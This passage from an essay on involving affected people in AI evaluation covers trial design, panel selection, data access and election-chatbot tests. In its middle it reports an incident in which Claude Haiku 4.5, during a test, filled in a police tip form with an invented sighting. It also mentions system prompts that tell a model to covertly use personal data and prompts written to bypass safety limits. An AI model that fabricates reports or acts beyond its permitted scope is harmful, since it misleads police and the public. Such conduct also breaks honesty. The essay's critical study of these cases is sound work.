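- people who have neither claimed such benefits nor had the training
- professional evaluators who have never claimed
- mixed teams of claimants and professional evaluators

Comparing the two untrained groups would show how much experience of claiming helps. Comparing the mixed teams with the all-professional ones would show whether working with claimants improves on what evaluators already do. All the teams would need to be the same size and have the same time, pay, instructions and access to the chatbot. Researchers cannot randomly assign experience of claiming benefits, so they would have to recruit claimants and non-claimants of similar age, education and familiarity with chatbots. But they could randomly choose which claimants and professionals work in mixed teams.

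The results would depend a lot on who chose the faults, because professionals would tend to plant the kinds they look for and claimants the kinds they have met. The researchers could take half from known technical weaknesses and half from confirmed complaints about similar services. The teams would probably also find some real faults that nobody had planted. Someone who did not know which team had reported a fault could try to reproduce it or check the chatbot's advice against the benefit rules. If a complaint can't be settled this way, such as that the chatbot sounds suspicious of claimants, the researchers could report how many people in each group agreed with it, without declaring either group right.

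The teams should also see some conversations that contain no fault. The participants in Glasgow eventually doubted the planted biography, but people repeatedly told to look more closely may start to doubt anything. If a team flags 80% of the faulty conversations and 70% of the sound ones, its flags barely distinguish between the two. Each team could therefore work first without this prompting, then with the same prompts as every other team.

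To decide whom to involve, the agency would need to know how many faults each team found and how many of those the other teams also found. Suppose that one professional team finds 12 of the 20 planted faults. A second professional team also finds 12, but 10 of them are the same, so together the two teams find 14. A team of claimants finds only 9, of which 6 are the same as the first team's, so adding them to the first team instead brings the total to 15. The claimants therefore add more to the first team's findings than the second professional team does, even though they find fewer faults overall. The agency would still have to weigh the one extra fault against the time spent checking the claimants' false alarms.

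The trial would need many more people than the workshops had. Members of a team influence one another, so researchers should count teams, not individuals. Suppose that similar teams vary in the share of faults they find, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the true difference between two kinds of team is 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need approximately

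2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 10²

teams of each kind, which comes to 36. With four people in a team, that is 144 people of each kind. For a difference of 20 points, 9 teams of each kind would be roughly enough. The studies in Hawai'i, in Glasgow and at the AI conference each involved three or four groups. Even with as many comparison groups, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about 30 points or more.

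The serious drawback of planting faults is that the researchers decide in advance what counts as a fault. Convict criminologists say that former prisoners also ask different questions, and a second trial could test whether claimants do too. Before the chatbot's release, each team would write 20 test cases, and the researchers would run them all. Some months later, the researchers would contact a random sample of users, including those who had never complained, and find out what had gone wrong for them, such as a missed payment or an incorrectly completed form. They could then see which team had best anticipated these problems in its tests.

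If claimants did no better than other untrained people in either trial, the agency might still benefit from involving more people, but those people would not have to be claimants. If claimants found confirmed faults that everyone else missed, their experience would be the most likely explanation. The agency and the claimants should agree on how to interpret each result before the trials begin, as Matias and Price recommend.

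## Who counts as affected, and who can speak for them

When an agency tests its chatbot with benefit claimants, those who volunteer may differ from other claimants. Convict criminologists have argued for years about a similar problem in their own membership.

### Who becomes a convict criminologist

In *Activist Criminology*, the published version of her presidential address to the American Society of Criminology, Belknap (2015) urged criminologists to campaign for justice and to diversify their own ranks. She also criticised convict criminology for being mostly white and male. Aresti and Darke (2016), in *Practicing Convict Criminology*, summarise her as objecting that the network lacked women, people of colour and LGBTQ scholars who had served time.

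Ross and other members replied in 2016 that most prisoners are men, so there are few women to recruit, and that women may also be less likely than men to go to university after prison. UK figures give this reply some support. Aresti and Darke, who help to run the British network, put the UK prison population at about 81,000 men and 3,900 women. A random sample of 20 people from that population would include no women 39% of the time.

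But the same reasoning works against the network when applied to race. Aresti and Darke acknowledge that ethnic minorities are heavily overrepresented in British prisons, so a network that reflected the prison population would have many ethnic minority members. They could point to only a few who had served time. A count of prisoners on a given day also understates how many women have been to prison, because women tend to serve shorter sentences. Ten women who serve six weeks each, one after another, add the same amount to the daily count as one man who serves sixty weeks.

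Earle and colleagues think the explanation lies less in numbers than in what prison does to women. Many have to rebuild a family after release, which leaves little time for a degree. Danica Darley, one of the co-authors, also emphasises stigma. People judge a woman with a conviction twice, once for breaking the law and again for failing to be what they expect of a woman. Darley hid her own sentence for years, even from people close to her. When she started telling other academics, some hugged her or applauded, and once people ignored her completely. Many women in prison have also experienced earlier trauma, and may not want a career that keeps making them revisit it.

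Social class matters too, though Aresti and Darke say Belknap barely mentioned it. They quote Alan Mobley, an American convict criminologist, who describes the group as mostly middle class and of European descent. Mobley writes that for many poor prisoners, prison was routine, almost a rite of passage, while the middle-class prisoners found it bizarre, and some began to study it for that reason. If he is right, these researchers were unusual among prisoners in finding prison strange. That may have helped them notice customs that others took for granted, but they were badly placed to explain what it is like to grow up expecting to go to prison.

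A convict criminologist is someone who survived prison, managed to study, usually earned the doctorate the founders required, and chose to disclose a conviction. Each step excludes some people, and not at random. David Honeywell's memories can help the designers of a therapy for suicidal prisoners, but he may have survived because of something that the men who died lacked.

This does little harm to a claim that others can check. Irwin was an unusual ex-prisoner, but surveys partly confirmed his account of the inmate code. The greater danger is that hypotheses the group never raises will go untested.

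### The false tip in Philadelphia

Convict criminologists can at least tell who has had the experience they study, because a prison has a list of everyone it has held. It is less clear who counts as a convict criminologist. Belknap was reluctant to use the name for academics who had never served time, while the British network has no formal membership and lets people decide for themselves whether they belong.

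A chatbot company's list of account holders may include hundreds of millions of people. A list that long is little help in choosing a panel, especially when outputs are personalised and two users may have met quite different problems. The list also leaves out people without accounts whom the chatbot affects.

An incident in July 2026 shows how far removed affected people can be from an AI system. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing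 someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases the company had found, including this one, had minimal real-world impact.

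If only actual harm counts, this may have affected only the officials who had to look into it afterwards. If risk counts as well, it also affected the victim's family, detectives who might have wasted days on the tip, and any man they might have stopped near that street. None of these people had used Claude, and because the company was running a test, nobody had deployed it on them either. The model chose the page at random from the web, so nobody could have identified them beforehand and invited them to take part.

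The evaluators could still have consulted people of the right kind. Someone who runs a police tip line knows the problems a false tip causes and might have asked whether the model could submit forms. A careful engineer might have asked that too, but the tip line's staff have more reason to think of it.

The incident also raises the question of who can speak for people who are absent. The police statement invoked "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Police may well understand what a false lead does to a family. But they also have their own interests, and a family whose case has gone unsolved for years might have complaints about the police as well as about Anthropic. An evaluator who asked only the police would not hear those complaints.

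It helps to ask who is affected by a particular fault rather than by the whole system. An evaluator could find and telephone people who run public forms that an AI agent might fill in, whereas "everyone affected by Claude" is too broad to be much of a group.

### Táíwò on deference

Finding the right group does not settle which of its members to listen to. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with a phone call from Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black, and who offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents came to the United States from Nigeria under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers. That helped him get into advanced classes at school, then university, and eventually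 the sort of job that leads journalists to call. He writes that if he had grown up in the neighbourhood Helen had in mind, he and Helen probably would not have been on the phone.

Táíwò argues that people from a disadvantaged group who reach the rooms where decisions are made, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, have usually had advantages that most of the group lack. If the others in the room defer to them as representatives, the group's best-off members gain control of its agenda, which he calls "elite capture". This can happen even if everyone is sincere. One of his examples is directly relevant to convict criminology, since it concerns prisoners, who can't join a discussion about freedom on a university campus.

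Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but objects to turning it into a habit of deferring. He also doubts that suffering teaches people much, since it can as easily damage them, and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". He presents this as a conviction he can't prove, but it fits what Earle and colleagues say about women who would rather not relive prison. The people a system has hurt most may be the least able or willing to sit on a panel about it.

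Táíwò's essay does not count how often deference goes wrong, and he concedes that it is often an improvement on what went before. The person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. Better-off members also have an advantage as witnesses, because they risk less by being frank. Kropotkin's prisoners praised the food because they feared a flogging, and someone who needs next week's benefit payment to cover the rent has a reason not to criticise the agency that pays it.

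### An imagined panel of welfare claimants

Some invented figures show how serious the problem could be. An agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and uses an AI system to suspend claims that look suspicious. 20,000 of them have no reliable internet access, so they miss online requests for documents. The system wrongly suspends 30% of their claims, compared with 5% of everyone else's, which means 6,000 wrongful suspensions in this group and 4,000 among the other 80,000 people.

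The agency advertises on its website for claimants to join a panel that will meet by video. One in 100 of the people with good internet access applies, and one in 1,000 of those without, perhaps with help from a relative. The agency therefore has 800 applicants with good access and 20 without, and picks 20 of them by lot. There is a 61% chance that the panel includes nobody without good access, the group that suffers most of the wrongful suspensions.

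This panel might well ask for an app that confirms when a document has arrived. That would be sensible, and the agency could truthfully say it had listened to claimants, but the app would do nothing for people who never saw the request for the document.

A bigger panel of 200 members would include about five people without reliable internet access. They could explain that the requests never reach them, and an analyst could then check the records, but they would lose any vote by a wide margin. If the agency treats panel members as witnesses, it needs only a few from each group whose experiences might differ. The panel's make-up matters far more if members are treated as representatives who decide by majority, and so does the fact that no claimant elected them.

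Táíwò proposes building new rooms instead of managing who speaks in the existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month residents were complaining that the water was discoloured and smelt alarming. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbours and showed that the official report was wrong. The official who oversaw the switch was African-American, like many of the residents, but this shared identity had not protected them.

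For this to work, the residents needed taps connected to the river and a laboratory that would test their water, but they did not need to be typical of anyone else. The agency could similarly take a list of suspended claims and visit the claimants at home. That costs more than a video call, but it reaches the people who know what went wrong.

### How AI researchers find participants

AI researchers seem to rely heavily on organisations and people they already know. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects that involved the public in developing AI. Researchers in 22 projects recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and online communities. Seventeen projects used advertisements, social media or other media, ten used personal networks and six used events. Some projects combined several of these methods.

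Users of the system took part in 24 of the 37 projects, and decision subjects in only 14. Some researchers left people out deliberately. One project built a tool for hospital staff and did not recruit patients, who were harder to involve and had a less direct connection to it. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so these proportions may not hold for the field, and most of the projects were about building systems, not evaluating them. But the tendency is unsurprising, since users are easier to find than people who have never heard of the system.

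Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom depended on personal networks. Contacting strangers was less reliable. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits but got no successful collaborations. Another deliberately contacted strangers anyway, because relying on existing contacts means "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third regretted leaving out a group, although including it could have added years to the study, partly because of ethics approval. This researcher thought even a small, biased sample of the group would have been better than none.

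That last view is right if the aim is to discover a problem, but not if the researchers then treat the small sample as a measure of what the group thinks.

Kim and colleagues had the same difficulty. They approached ten researchers they already knew of, and five agreed to an interview. They acknowledge that personal networks and interests influenced the selection. They did not interview any community groups, who might have explained differently why those emails went unanswered. One interviewee suspected mistrust, since researchers are always "working in the wake of" whatever their university has done to a community before.

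Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers record refusals and failed approaches as well as successes. Even the successes are poorly documented, since 20 of the 37 projects did not explain how they had recruited every group that took part. Someone reading an evaluation can judge the opinions of a panel of twelve claimants much better if they know whether the agency asked fifteen people or five thousand, and which kinds of people said no.

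### Matching the method to the question

Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues that researchers disagree over whom to involve partly because they draw on different traditions. Participatory action research, which developed in fields such as social work and urban planning, tries to give power to the people most affected. Participatory design began in Scandinavian labour movements but now tends to focus on improving products for their users. Deliberative democracy, the tradition behind citizens' assemblies, brings together a random sample of the public, balanced for characteristics such as age and region. Young wants AI projects to begin with the most affected. She thinks they will suggest specific changes that also protect everyone else, though she does not claim that they represent everybody.

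That is often true of plain faults, such as a form that loses documents, but it is less likely when interests conflict. If the agency checked every suspension by hand, it would make fewer wrongful ones, but it might also pay other claimants later. The people whose money it had wrongly stopped could explain how bad that was, but they could not decide on their own how long everyone else should wait.

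No way of choosing participants is best for every purpose, so an evaluator should start from what she wants to know.

An open call, which anyone can answer, is good for finding out whether a fault exists. It hardly matters that the people who respond are unusual, because one report that an engineer can reproduce is enough. But an open call cannot show how common the fault is. A hundred complaints might come from a few of the hundred thousand people who have the same problem, or from one busy online forum.

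Community organisations are better at recognising patterns. A welfare adviser who has seen 300 suspended claims can compare them, as Rodríguez did with COMPAS scores, and may notice that most of her clients had recently moved house. She can also reach people who would never answer an agency's email. But she meets only those who look for help, and her organisation has its own priorities. If she comes to the meeting without her clients, the evaluator gets her view of what matters to them. One of Kim's interviewees preferred grassroots groups because they can bring their own members into a project.

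Random selection can show how common a problem is, provided that most of the people chosen agree to take part. In the imagined agency, where the system wrongly suspends 10% of claimants, evaluators could estimate that rate to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 400. The agency could also ensure that people without reliable internet access made up a fifth of the sample, but only if it had recorded who they were. Random selection works poorly for rare faults. If a fault affects one claimant in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that nobody in the sample has experienced it.

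Citizens' assemblies use random selection for another purpose, to learn what the public would accept after discussion. Young mentions forums run by Meta and Stanford in which thousands of people from around the world considered, among other things, whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. A random sample suits a question like this because no small group has a special right to answer it. Young worries that such discussions stay abstract, and that the opinions of people with little at stake can drown out those of people with a lot at stake.

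To learn how a harm happens and what it does to people, an evaluator should select people by exposure, starting with those the fault has affected. The agency could draw names at random from its list of suspended claims, so that it didn't hear only from people who had complained. It would also need to talk to some claimants whose payments had continued. Otherwise, if most of the suspended claimants had recently moved house, it could mistake moving for the cause, even if just as many of the others had moved too.

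Selection by exposure comes closest to how convict criminologists recruit former prisoners, but it depends on a record of whom the system has reached. The Philadelphia police had such a record, because the false tip was stored on their website. But it was mixed in with other spam, and they could not tell what it was until Anthropic told them.

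## What evaluators can learn when the developer controls access

Finding the people affected by a fault achieves little unless they or someone working with them can examine the system. Convict criminologists have had the same problem in prisons, where the authorities decide which researchers may enter and can count a criminal record against an applicant.

### David Honeywell's vetting

David Honeywell, a criminologist who had been suicidal in prison, joined the University of Manchester in 2019 to help develop a talking therapy for suicidal prisoners. The National Health Service funded the four-year PROSPECT study, and the sponsors insisted that the team include someone with lived experience. In *The indelible stain of lived experience*, Honeywell recalls that he had served his last sentence in one of the four prisons the team planned to study, and had earned his university entrance qualifications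 there.

Vetting began with a criminal record check. Honeywell learned the result from a generic email that listed everyone's outcome, with "rejected" next to his name. A prison governor appealed on his behalf four times, but it turned out the governor also needed permission from the Ministry of Justice. The appeals stopped there, for reasons Honeywell says he will never know. After two years he gave up the full-time post but remained a co-investigator, in what he calls a more consultancy role. He was still a co-investigator in October 2023, when the *Irish Probation Journal* published his paper *A Critical Reflection on Being a Lived Experience Researcher*.

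Prisons do let some of their critics in. According to Earle and colleagues, including Honeywell himself, all the prison officials and academics backed Honeywell's involvement. He has also taken groups of students into a prison that once held him. Bill Davies, another former prisoner, won the Ministry of Justice's support in 2019 for a course he had set up in a high-security prison. The ministry may have thought that long contact with suicidal prisoners carried more risk than a class or a visit, but it didn't tell Honeywell its reasons, so he could not answer them.

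He could still use his memories and research training to comment on the study's design. But those memories dated from the 1990s, and he could not interview current prisoners or see what had changed. Some prisoners might have told him things they would not tell his colleagues.

The sponsors could require the university to hire someone like Honeywell but had no power to make the ministry let him in. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI if it told developers to consult affected people without giving those people a right to see anything.

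### How the two gatekeepers differ

AI developers are much more open than prisons in one respect. Anyone can create an account with a public chatbot and ask it where to vote without a ministry first checking their record. But this is true only of systems with public users, so a family in Allegheny County cannot try out the tool that scores it.

The developer also keeps control after it grants access. It writes the terms of use and can close the account of anyone who breaks them. It holds the logs, which record what users asked and what the system answered, and it can change the model the day after a test. Researchers who study social media have already lost access they relied on. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following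 year.

A developer can't make its users forget what they know, just as prison authorities can't make a released prisoner forget. A user who saves her conversations has better evidence than Irwin's memory, but other people may be unable to check it. Researchers could check Irwin's memory by asking other prisoners and ex-convicts, but when a user reports a bad answer, the developer may already have replaced the version that produced it. The new version is usually better, but outsiders then can't reproduce the old fault.

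### One person's answers, and many people's

A single saved answer can be enough to settle a complaint. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, mention a customer service chatbot that invented a refund policy. A tribunal ruled that the company "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate". The tribunal could rule without knowing how often the chatbot made such mistakes or why, but an evaluator needs to know both and can't learn either from one conversation. Decision subjects may not have a conversation to save, only a letter with the decision.

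Pooling many people's answers shows how much they vary and who gets the worse ones. For example, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results, up to late October, of a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner founded, commissioned the test. When researchers asked in Spanish about voting, the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

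A voter who asked in Spanish and got nothing would have no reason to suspect that English worked better. A bilingual voter could ask in both languages, but she might attribute the difference to chance. If voters shared their results, they would need only about 82 answers in each language to detect the gap. The same calculation gave 385 job applications from each group because the gap there was smaller.

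People who share their results are volunteers, and they may mostly send in the answers that annoyed them. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same questions, as Wang and colleagues did, but then they learn nothing about what people would have asked.

### Testing through the developer interface

Evaluators who want thousands of answers usually use the API, an interface that lets a program send requests straight to a model without opening the app that most people use. They can repeat a question a hundred times or change one word and see whether the answers change. Affected people can use the API too if they can program or work with somebody who can, and they can supply questions that a programmer would not think of.

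For the voting test, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races by late October. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

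NPR's November article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable but limited. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. A program that collects replies through the developer interface would not record the banner, which is part of the website. But other companies build products on that interface, and their customers may not see the banner either.

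The banner also doesn't correct the answer. A voter might read a wrong deadline next to a link to the right one and not click because she thinks she already knows it. Researchers could find out whether this happens by watching voters use the website, but not by collecting more answers through the developer interface.

The nonprofit's check on the web is conclusive only if it is large enough. Suppose Claude gives a wrong answer a third of the time through the developer interface. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error rate ten percentage points lower on the web, researchers would need about 315 answers from each. For a difference of five points, they would need more than 1,300 from each. With a few dozen answers, the two error rates could look similar even if the safeguards helped a lot.

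The same argument had taken place before the previous presidential election. In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University and questioned five models through their developer interfaces. They rated more than half of the responses inaccurate. Burke's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesman who called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person would normally experience. He added that companies building on Meta's model should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether the guide covered elections.

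A company's promises can be hard to check for the same reason. OpenAI had pledged that month to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the GPT-4 responses in the test mentioned the site. OpenAI may have broken its promise, or kept it only in ChatGPT. Testers could have found out which by also using the app.

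States United's *AI and Elections* did test the products as voters would use them. In January and February 2026, its researchers collected 402 responses from a free ChatGPT account, from Google's AI in a private browsing session, and from Google's AI in an account that had browsed sites sceptical of elections. The services were inconsistent about where they sent voters for information, whichever way the researchers asked. No company could call this test unrealistic, but it was hundreds of times smaller than the October one. A sensible design would be to search widely for errors through the developer interface, then ask a random sample of the same questions in the app on the same day.

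The date matters because the products keep changing. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), six days before Gardner published, OpenAI announced that official voting information was now available inside ChatGPT. Any ChatGPT answers from early October may therefore come from a version of the product that voters no longer had by election day. Microsoft also told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

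Testers did not need inside access to spot the errors. In 2024, four of the five models generated the false claim that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before the election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. Nevada's secretary of state was among the testers, but anyone who had registered on election day would have known the claim was false.

### Logs and decision records

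None of these tests shows how many voters received a wrong answer, which the developer could work out from its logs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules about 0.002%. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is no more than about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be double or half that.

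An outsider can only compare these figures with Gardner's, and the comparison doesn't establish that a third of election conversations contained a mistake. Most of those conversations were probably not about how to vote, people may not talk to a chatbot the way they type into Google, and the website has its banner. Anthropic could measure the error rate by taking the real questions about deadlines and polling places from its logs and checking the replies.

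Outsiders also have to trust the company's categories. For example, a question about getting time off work on a particular Tuesday may or may not count as a conversation about voting. Voters could help define such categories without reading anyone else's conversations.

For systems that make or inform decisions, the equivalent of a log is a record of each case that includes the information entered, the score produced and what officials did next. An analyst needs these records to find gaps between groups that no single applicant can see. The county can also use them to check the parent's suspicion about repeated false reports.

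Still, a log covers only the conversation. It may show that a voter received the wrong date, but not whether she then stayed at home or found the right date on a poster. A case record may contain a false report without any sign that it is false. To find out, somebody has to ask the people concerned, and the log or record at least makes it possible to find them.

### Hidden instructions and the model itself

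Even complete logs would not show why a chatbot behaved as it did. Part of the reason may be its system prompt, which contains instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything and which users normally can't see.

Lin and colleagues collected the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and classified 3,249 instructions as either protecting users or working against them. Almost every product had at least one protective instruction, but roughly 40% also had at least one that worked against users. One prompt instructed the model to work a user's personal information subtly into its replies and never reveal that it was doing so. A user might notice that the replies were oddly well informed, but she could not rely on the product to explain why.

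A model may not follow its instructions, so they don't establish how it behaves. Counting instructions also tends to favour long prompts, and some of the classifications are debatable. Lin and colleagues classify an instruction never to discuss emotional topics, and to offer no support if the user persists, as problematic, but a company might defend it for a coding assistant. It would be worth asking people who had turned to such a product in distress. Lin and colleagues call their framework "user-centric", but they derived its categories from existing guidelines, regulations and expert review.

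The most complete access covers the model, its code and its training data. An evaluator with a working copy can run the test that Glenn Rodríguez could only approximate with other prisoners' COMPAS results. She can also keep an old version and reproduce a fault after the developer has fixed it. Few affected people could do much with a model's internal numbers on their own, but they benefit if someone who can has agreed to investigate their questions. That evaluator would still need witnesses, because the model contains no record of how its answers affected people.

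### Donated data and protection for testers

When a developer refuses access, people can give researchers their own data. Many chatbots let users download their past conversations, and data protection law in the EU and the UK entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. A benefit claimant in Britain could request her file and pass it to a welfare adviser, who could compare it with other claimants' files.

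Data donation works much less well for people who don't know that a system scored them, because they have no reason to ask for their data. It also yields only what the organisation holds about each donor, which seldom includes the system prompt or the model. A donated conversation may contain details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to share them.

People who actively test a system also risk having a thorough test mistaken for misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds proposals for standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a way to pass them on to other developers whose systems might have the same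 flaw.

Testers in the United States still have no general legal protection of this kind and depend largely on each company's policy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks. The Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The decision stands until the next round of exemptions in 2027.

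Account suspension may deter affected people more than it deters academics. A researcher who loses an account loses some work, while someone who uses a chatbot to write letters to the benefits office may lose help she depends on. If a developer protected only testers with university posts, she would have less protection than they do, even though she would be taking the greater risk.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

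Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data even if the company doesn't want to share it. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to provide data for research on systemic risks, which include risks to elections, fundamental rights and children.

The European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules in August 2026 by designating it a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*) remarks that the label is odd, in notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. The Commission used it because ChatGPT can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services. The Act allows four months between designation and compliance, so the duties begin to apply to ChatGPT around December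 2026, and nobody yet knows how well researchers will fare.

Experience with other companies suggests that it may be slow. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access. X then had six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

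Researchers and companies may also disagree about what data researchers are entitled to. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules under it define "data". She argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A researcher could learn from a weekly table of topics how many people asked ChatGPT about voting, but not which answers misled them.

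Affected people can't apply on their own behalf. Authorities grant the fullest access only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. These conditions resemble the doctorate that convict criminology's founders required, and they exclude most of the same people. Honeywell would probably qualify, but most former prisoners would have to find an academic partner. The law also doesn't help parents in Allegheny County, or anyone affected by a system too small for the list.

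### What a court can force out

Courts can sometimes order the release of material that no researcher could obtain by asking. The full texts of the Chicago police complaints became public only because the Invisible Institute sued, and the volunteers needed them to notice what the police had played down in their summaries. HRDAG describes the records as a big, unstructured mass of data, which is apparently typical when police hand over records, so a successful lawsuit may still leave a lot of sorting to do.

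The public has some legal claim to the Chicago police's records because the police are a public body. A private developer has no comparable duty to release its logs to anyone who asks. People may have more success requesting records from the county or hospital that uses a system than from the company that built it, though the company may object that its method is a trade secret, as the makers of COMPAS did.

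Criminal courts can go further. Lin and colleagues cite a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison for writing system prompts that bypassed an AI companion's ethical limits. The court could examine instructions that the app's users would never have seen. But it was judging the developers' conduct, so it had no reason to measure the app's effects on users in general.

A lawsuit can also change a product without giving outsiders much information about it. Boutopoulou describes a settlement worth billions of dollars, subject to a court's approval, in which Meta agreed in August 2026 to introduce time limits and other protections for American teenagers. She asks who will be able to check independently whether the protections work. Teenagers could say whether they had found a way round the time limits, but researchers would need Meta's data to find out how many had.

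Litigation remains available to those who can afford it or find someone to represent them. It works better for disputes over old paper records than for disputes over a chatbot, which may have changed several times before the first hearing. A claimant who expects to sue should save her conversations with their dates and ask the company early to preserve its records.

### Privacy, security and misuse

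Developers have good reasons for some of their limits on access. Logs contain details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and users did not write them for researchers to read. Lin and colleagues accept that keeping system prompts private is partly legitimate, because attackers could use the prompts to write inputs that override the system's instructions, and competitors could copy the design. Developers also worry that someone seeking dangerous information could pose as a tester to get it.

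These reasons do not all apply to every kind of access. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold raw logs but hardly a reason to withhold a system prompt, which the company wrote itself. The risk of misuse matters when testers try to obtain instructions for a weapon but matters very little when they ask about polling places.

Developers can protect privacy by publishing totals, as Anthropic did. Totals show how common a topic is, but outsiders can't check them or look for something the company didn't count. For serious faults, it would be better to let approved researchers analyse records on the developer's computers and take away only their results. The researchers could also invite users to share particular conversations, so that a voter who had received a wrong date could agree to an interview without exposing anyone else's messages.

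Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors for a confidential review before release. Prompts that met the standard could receive a public certificate, and developers of the rest would get a report on what to fix. Confidentiality would protect the design and keep the prompts away from attackers. However, users would have to trust both the auditors and the standard, and a certificate would soon be out of date if the company could change the prompt without another review.

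A developer can keep its formula secret and still let people test their own cases. Rodríguez could have tested his score without seeing the COMPAS formula if the company had run his assessment again with a different answer to question 19. A developer or public agency could offer this to anyone who disputes a score, and limit the number of attempts so that people could not reconstruct the whole formula or search for the answers that produce the most favorable score. An adviser who helped many people could collect their results, with permission, and see whether the same question kept causing problems.

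Testers who look for dangerous behaviour could register beforehand and privately report what they find, which would give the developer time to fix it. If the developer also kept the old version for a year, an independent evaluator could still check a user's complaint after the fix.

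## Who sets the questions and acts on the answers

Even when outsiders can check a complaint, the developer decides which complaints to investigate and whether to change anything afterwards. How much of that power the developer should share depends on why affected people should take part.

### Better knowledge and a right to a say

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two motives for involving people in designing technology. Some designers expect participation to produce better results. Others think it is right to include the people a technology may affect. In evaluation, a better result is a more accurate picture of what a system does. The moral argument is usually that people have a right to a say in whatever governs them. Disability and mental health campaigners express this as "nothing about us without us", a slogan that prison researchers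 have borrowed.

Affected people can have a right to a say even if they add nothing to the evaluators' knowledge. Suppose a welfare agency finds that claimants detect no faults in its fraud-detection system that professionals miss. The agency still has to choose how strict to make the system. A strict setting catches 900 fraudulent claims a year and wrongly suspends 3,000 honest ones, while a lenient setting catches 700 and wrongly suspends 1,000. An evaluator can measure these figures, but they don't show whether catching 200 more fraudulent claims is worth stopping the payments of 2,000 more honest people. Claimants have at least as much right as the evaluator to a say in that decision.

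A man with a conviction for benefit fraud may know better than anyone how to fool the system, so evaluators might be wise to hire him, but that knowledge gives him no special right to decide how strict the system should be.

The two arguments also have different implications. If simulated claimants could accurately predict the problems of real ones, an evaluator who wanted only knowledge could stop asking real claimants. Delgado and colleagues found that some AI projects already use human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people they want to involve. But even an accurate stand-in can't exercise someone else's right. A right to a say in how strict the system should be also doesn't entitle claimants to decide how many people it wrongly suspended, which has to be determined from the records. Scientists who fear for their data could therefore let claimants help set the standard without letting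 them alter the measurements.

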